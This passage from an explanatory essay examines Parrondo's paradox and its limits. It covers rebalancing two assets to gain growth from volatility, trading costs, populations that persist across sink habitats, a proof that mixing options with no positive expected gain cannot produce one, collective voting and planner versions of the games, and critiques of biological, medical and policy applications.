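They are right about expected wealth. In the table for the doubling-or-third stock, rebalancing even lowers the average, from 108.3 to 107.7, because it keeps moving money out of the asset with the higher expected return. But the difference in growth becomes substantial over time. In their own example, the rebalanced pair grows by about 1.2 percent a year in the long run, while the growth rate of the pair left alone tends to zero. That difference matters to an investor who cares more about the typical outcome than the average one.

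Rebalancing can raise expected wealth if prices tend to reverse, because the investor then sells before poor returns and buys before good ones. If prices tend to keep moving in the same direction, rebalancing lowers expected wealth. Chambers and Zdanowicz attribute most of the gains that studies have found in real markets to price reversals.

Trading also costs money, which Maslov and Zhang ignore. When asked about investing this way, Shannon reportedly answered that commissions would cancel out the gains. George Szpiro concludes the same in *Lose to Win* for ordinary levels of volatility. The effect of trading costs depends on how often the investor trades. Stutzer's portfolio requires selling or buying stock worth about a tenth of total wealth each year, so a 1 percent fee on those trades would reduce its growth of nearly 1 percent by about 0.1 percentage points. Weekly rebalancing would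 cost considerably more. Leland (1996), in *Optimal Asset Rebalancing in the Presence of Transactions Costs*, showed that an investor who pays a proportional fee should not trade while the stock's share stays within a band around its target.

### Populations in poor habitats

Populations also grow by multiplication, and a species can spread its offspring over several habitats as an investor spreads money. Ecologists call a habitat a *sink* if a population confined to it would die out. In 1998 the biologists Vincent Jansen and Jin Yoshimura published a model in which a population that divides its offspring among habitats can persist even if every habitat is a sink.

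Suppose, using the numbers from the stock example, that a population in one habitat doubles in good years and falls to a third in bad years, while in another habitat it shrinks by 0.5 percent every year. It would die out in either habitat alone. But if a quarter of all the offspring settle in the first habitat each year and the rest in the second, the population grows by about 1.7 percent a year in the long run.

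*Global stability of an age-structured population model on several temporally variable patches* relates this result to migratory birds, which may breed too little in one habitat and die too often during winter in the other. Unlike the investor, the birds can benefit from all moving together, because the seasons change which habitat is better.

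## What the result teaches about choosing between bad options

Parrondo's games and the rebalanced portfolio work in different ways, but neither could work if every option were bad all the time. That rules out many situations where people might hope to use the paradox.

### The expected-gain test

If every option has an expected gain of zero or less in every possible state, no order, mixture or timing of the options has a positive expected gain.

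The proof for ordinary bets starts from the fact that, in every state the player can reach, every option has an expected gain of zero or less. The expected gain on the next play is an average over the states the player might be in, so it is also zero or less. The expected total gain is the sum of the expected gains on each play, so it can't be positive either.

The player may use any rule for choosing, including one that depends on past results. Varying the stake doesn't help, because a larger stake only multiplies an expected gain that is zero or negative. Stopping early doesn't help either, because sitting out a play has an expected gain of zero. The proof assumes some limit on the number of plays. A gambler with unlimited time and credit could keep doubling the stake until a win came, but real gamblers have limited time and credit.

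The proof for investments is similar. Suppose an investor puts fractions f₁, f₂ and so on of their wealth into options with expected factors m₁, m₂ and so on. In that period, the expected factor for the whole portfolio is

f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + …

The portfolio's expected factor is a weighted average of the options' expected factors, because the fractions add up to 1. If none of the options has an expected factor above 1, the portfolio doesn't either, and expected wealth cannot rise. The growth rate also cannot be positive, because the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average.

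This proof requires that none of the fractions is negative, which excludes borrowing. An investor who borrows a bad asset and sells it can profit from its decline. For example, someone with 100 dollars could sell 100 dollars' worth of borrowed stock with an expected factor of 0.9 and hold 200 dollars in cash that loses 0.5 percent. They would expect to have 199 dollars in cash and owe stock worth 90, a gain of 9 dollars.

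No system for switching between ordinary casino bets can have a positive expected gain. On a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, a bet on red wins 18 times in 37 and loses an average of 1/37 of the stake, and the other standard bets lose just as much. Blackjack is a partial exception because the cards already dealt change the odds of the next hand, so a player who counts them can sometimes find a favourable bet.

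*Markov Chains Applied to Parrondo's Paradox* (Molinero and Mégnien, 2023) describes a version of Parrondo's games for a roulette table. Game A is a one-euro bet on red. In game B, the player wins one euro on the numbers 1 to 3 if their capital is a multiple of three, and on the numbers 1 to 28 otherwise. Each game loses money on average when played alone, but if the player tosses a coin to choose between them before each play, they gain about 0.01 euros a play on average, according to Luck's formula.

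Molinero and Mégnien give two reasons why this wouldn't work in a casino. Casino odds don't depend on the player's capital, and no casino game is as favourable as game B's good coin. The second reason is decisive. Gamblers can get around the first by choosing their bets according to their capital, but they can't make a casino pay even money on 28 numbers out of 37, which would lose it an average of 0.51 euros a spin.

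Game B passes the test because of its good coin, and the doubling-or-third stock passes because its expected factor is above 1. But passing does not guarantee a profit. A player who strictly alternates games A and B still loses, despite often tossing the good coin.

### Choosing by the state

Players who know their own capital can do much better than any fixed pattern. They play A when their capital is a multiple of three and B otherwise, so they never toss the bad coin. Without bias, the shares of plays at the three remainders satisfy these equations:

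- π₀ = 1/4 π₁ + 3/4 π₂
- π₁ = 1/2 π₀ + 1/4 π₂
- π₂ = 1/2 π₀ + 3/4 π₁

The shares add up to 1, so π₀ = 13/37, π₁ = 10/37 and π₂ = 14/37. Game A breaks even on 13/37 of the plays, and the good coin gains an average of half a unit on the other 24/37. The average profit is therefore 12/37, or about 0.324 units a play, which is more than four times the 0.0757 units from ABABB, the best fixed pattern.

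This player's capital is a multiple of three on 35.1 percent of plays, slightly more often than when a coin toss chooses the game. That does no harm, because the player always plays A in those cases. With ε at 0.005, the strategy still earns 0.314 per play. Unlike the random mixture, it wins at every bias the rules allow.

R. Iyengar and R. Kohli argued in 2003 that the paradox becomes trivial if the player can choose a game on each turn. Parrondo, Dinis and colleagues recount this argument in *Collective decision making and paradoxical games* (2014) and call it "itself quite trivial", but they agree that a single player's best strategy is to choose each game according to their current capital. The criticism limits the paradox's practical use, because blind switching is only worth considering when people can't observe the state or can't act on what they observe.

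In physics, someone who could see a particle's position and switch the sawtooth on and off accordingly would seem to break the second law of thermodynamics. The law still holds because acquiring the information, or later erasing it, unavoidably produces entropy. In *Optimal strategies in collective Parrondo games*, Dinis and Parrondo describe a case in which blind strategies win and a well-informed one loses, although they note that economics has no such limit, which might make blind strategies seem pointless there.

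### When everyone must play the same game

The difficulty arises when many players with different amounts of capital must all play the same game on each turn. In *Inefficiency of voting in Parrondo games*, Dinís and Parrondo (2014) let the players vote. Each player votes for the game that gives them the better chance on the next toss, which is A for those whose capital is a multiple of three and B for everyone else. The whole group then plays the game with more votes.

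A large group that votes this way ends up playing B forever. Game A needs at least half the votes, but repeated play of B brings the share of players whose capital is a multiple of three towards 5/13, or 38.5 percent. More than 60 percent of the players therefore keep voting for B, and with ε at 0.005 the group loses 0.0087 units a play. If the game is chosen by a coin toss instead, or by all the players voting at random, the group gains 0.0157 units a play, because regular plays of A keep that share low enough for B to be profitable.

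Small groups can escape this trap by luck. A wins the vote only if the share rises about 11.5 percentage points above its usual level. This happens often in a group of 20, where the share's standard deviation is about 11 points, compared with only about 5 points in a group of 100. In simulations with ε at 0.005, majority voting became a losing strategy somewhere between 50 and 100 players.

The group can keep voting and still win if game A needs fewer votes. Parrondo and colleagues found that, without bias, a large group plays ABB if A needs 5/13 of the votes. If A needs only slightly more than a third, the group can settle into playing ABABB.

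In another version, one player, the "dictator", chooses for everyone. The dictator follows the lone player's strategy and earns 0.324 a play, while the others earn 0.046, more than the 0.026 they would get from the best random mixture. One reason is that the dictator never chooses A twice in a row, because playing A always moves the dictator's capital off a multiple of three.

A planner who knows everyone's capital can also lose by looking only one turn ahead. In the other experiment by Dinis and Parrondo, a random half of the players play on each turn, and the planner chooses the game with the higher expected gain on that turn. The planner therefore chooses game B whenever fewer than 5/13 of the players have capital that is a multiple of three. But playing B raises that share, which makes the next play of B less profitable.

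When ε is 0.005, playing B repeatedly brings the share to 38.4 percent, just below the 38.5 percent at which the planner would switch to A. The planner therefore stays with B and loses, while choosing between the games at random or repeating the sequence ABB wins. Dinis and Parrondo compare the planner's strategy to "killing the goose that laid the golden eggs".

This result depends on how many people play on each turn. If everyone plays, one turn of B can move enough players to push the share above 5/13, and the planner returns to A. Without bias, the planner eventually repeats the winning pattern ABB. Ethier and Lee (2010), in *A discrete dynamical system for the greedy strategy at collective Parrondo games*, proved that the planner eventually plays B forever if no more than two-thirds of the players take part in each turn. Dinis and Parrondo had calculated that, with half taking part,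 the planner would return to A after forty turns of B. Ethier and Lee attribute this predicted return to computer rounding error.

A planner who looked further ahead would sometimes play A even when B had the higher expected gain on that turn. If everyone plays and there is no bias, the best long-run choice is the ABABB cycle that Dinis found. Just before the second A in the cycle, 35.5 percent of players are on a multiple of three. Playing B then would gain an average of 0.038 units, while A gains nothing. But A lowers that share to 32.2 percent, and the next two plays of B gain 0.081 and 0.129.

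The same problem can arise without randomness. Dinis and Parrondo describe a factory whose productivity falls while it runs and recovers while it is idle. Suppose it starts at full capacity, 100 units a day, and its productivity halves after about 0.7 days of continuous running. A manager who runs it whenever it can produce anything will get about 100 units in ten days, nearly all in the first few days.

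The best plan is to run the factory until its productivity has halved, then switch it on and off rapidly to keep productivity at that level. For the last 0.7 days it should run without a break, because its condition afterwards doesn't matter. This plan produces about 290 units. Dinis and Parrondo suggest that overtaxing trade and overusing natural resources cause similar losses.

### Claims about society and biology

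Harmer and Abbott suggested early on that harmful social or ecological trends might combine to good effect. In their example, a decline in either the birth rate or the death rate harms a society, but a decline in both might benefit it. This is a poor example of the paradox because a falling birth rate shrinks the population and a falling death rate enlarges it, so the two changes offset each other. Games A and B both lose money, so they can't simply cancel out.

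Klarreich gives changing jobs for a higher salary as an everyday use of the paradox. But a better-paid job is a better option, so the worker gains by moving to it and staying there.

Molinero and Mégnien describe a closer match, a model of organisms that can live alone or in colonies. Lone organisms, called nomads, die out in poor conditions. A colony grows if its size is between a critical minimum and the number its environment can support, but it also uses up resources, which lowers that number. In some simulations, both populations died out if they couldn't switch between the two ways of life, but survived if they switched periodically.

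In this model, the state includes the resources left in the environment. Living in a colony is favourable when resources are plentiful, and living as nomads gives the resources time to recover. Populations that switched between the two according to the available resources could even grow in the long run. The simulations show only that switching could help under the model's assumptions, although Scientific American presents the model as an explanation of how slime moulds live.

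Some researchers make much broader claims. In *Paradoxical Survival*, an article from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, Jin Ming Koh calls the paradox a potential "unifying fundamental characteristic of life itself". Similar patterns in many biological models are weak evidence for this. Each case still requires evidence that the separate strategies fail in nature and that switching between them prevents that failure.

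In 2018, Kang Hao Cheong and colleagues attributed the survival of multicellular organisms to Parrondo's paradox. Nelson and Masel objected in a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Unicellular survival precludes Parrondo's paradox* (2018), that single-celled organisms survive well on their own, so living as single cells is not a losing strategy. The objection is sound if survival is the measure of success. Alternating between single-celled and multicellular life might still be useful, but it would not combine two losing strategies into a winning one.

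A later paper, *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition*, models competition and cooperation between cells within an organism. It classes competition, which removes old cells, as a fair strategy and cooperation as a losing one. In the model, alternating between the two extends the organism's life and delays cancer. This fits the definition of the Parrondo effect, but it doesn't establish that real cells behave this way.

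Scientific American also reports on cancer treatment simulations that Jian-Yue Guan of Lanzhou University and colleagues published in August 2025. Doctors can give chemotherapy at intervals at the highest tolerable dose, or continuously at a low dose. Some tumour cells become resistant under the first approach, and the drug may be too weak to kill all the cancer cells under the second. In the simulations, switching between the two approaches at set times could work better than either alone, even without detailed monitoring.

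These results are not clinical evidence. Guan's group planned to test the idea on cells in the laboratory, but those tests would not show whether it helps patients. If it does, the lone player's results suggest that doctors who could measure how the tumour was changing might do better to base each treatment on those measurements than to follow a fixed schedule.

### Winning a match with a losing score

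Switching can also help when every option loses on average, if the aim is something other than a high expected gain. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) gives the example of a chess player with two styles. The attacking style wins 45 percent of games and loses 55 percent. The defensive style wins 10 percent, loses 15 percent and draws the rest. Both styles lose on average, whatever the score.

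In a two-game match, the player should attack in the first game, then defend after a win or attack again after a loss. This strategy wins 38.25 percent of matches, loses 30.25 percent, and draws the rest. Even the best fixed plan, defending in both games, loses more matches than it wins.

The expected score is still negative, as the test requires. The player finishes 0.18 games behind on average because most of their match wins are by one game and all their match losses are by two. They benefit because a narrow match win counts as much as a large one.

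In this example the state is the score, which affects only the result the player needs, not the odds of the next game. Neither style of play makes the other more effective. Parrondo's player, by contrast, can profit by switching games without looking at the state.

The weaker player's advantage disappears in long matches. Anselmi and Gaujal proved that if both styles lose on average, the probability of losing the match approaches 1 as the number of games increases, however the player switches between them. Their proof starts from the fact that the expected score falls with every game, which is also the basis of the expected-gain test. The advantage can last for some time if the styles are only slightly unfavourable. In one of their examples, the best match length for the weaker player is 32 games.

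### Questions to ask before citing the paradox

Abbott and Parrondo suggested to Klarreich that alternating between two policies that each raise unemployment might create jobs. Without further information, we would expect unemployment to still rise, at a rate between those produced by each policy alone. Four questions help identify when the suggestion could work.

- What is the state? Something must carry over from one policy to the next and change its effects. Government debt is one possibility.
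- How does one option change the state? Suppose, for example, that spending cuts destroy some jobs but reduce the debt.
- Which option is favourable in some state? A spending programme might create jobs when debt is low, but destroy more than it creates once debt is high. If neither policy ever creates jobs, alternating between them can't do so either. And if the government can measure its debt, it should probably use that to decide when to switch, instead of following a fixed timetable.
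- By which measure does each option lose? Both policies must raise unemployment over the long run when used alone. If one raises unemployment and the other raises inflation, a combination that people prefer may just be a compromise between two different harms.
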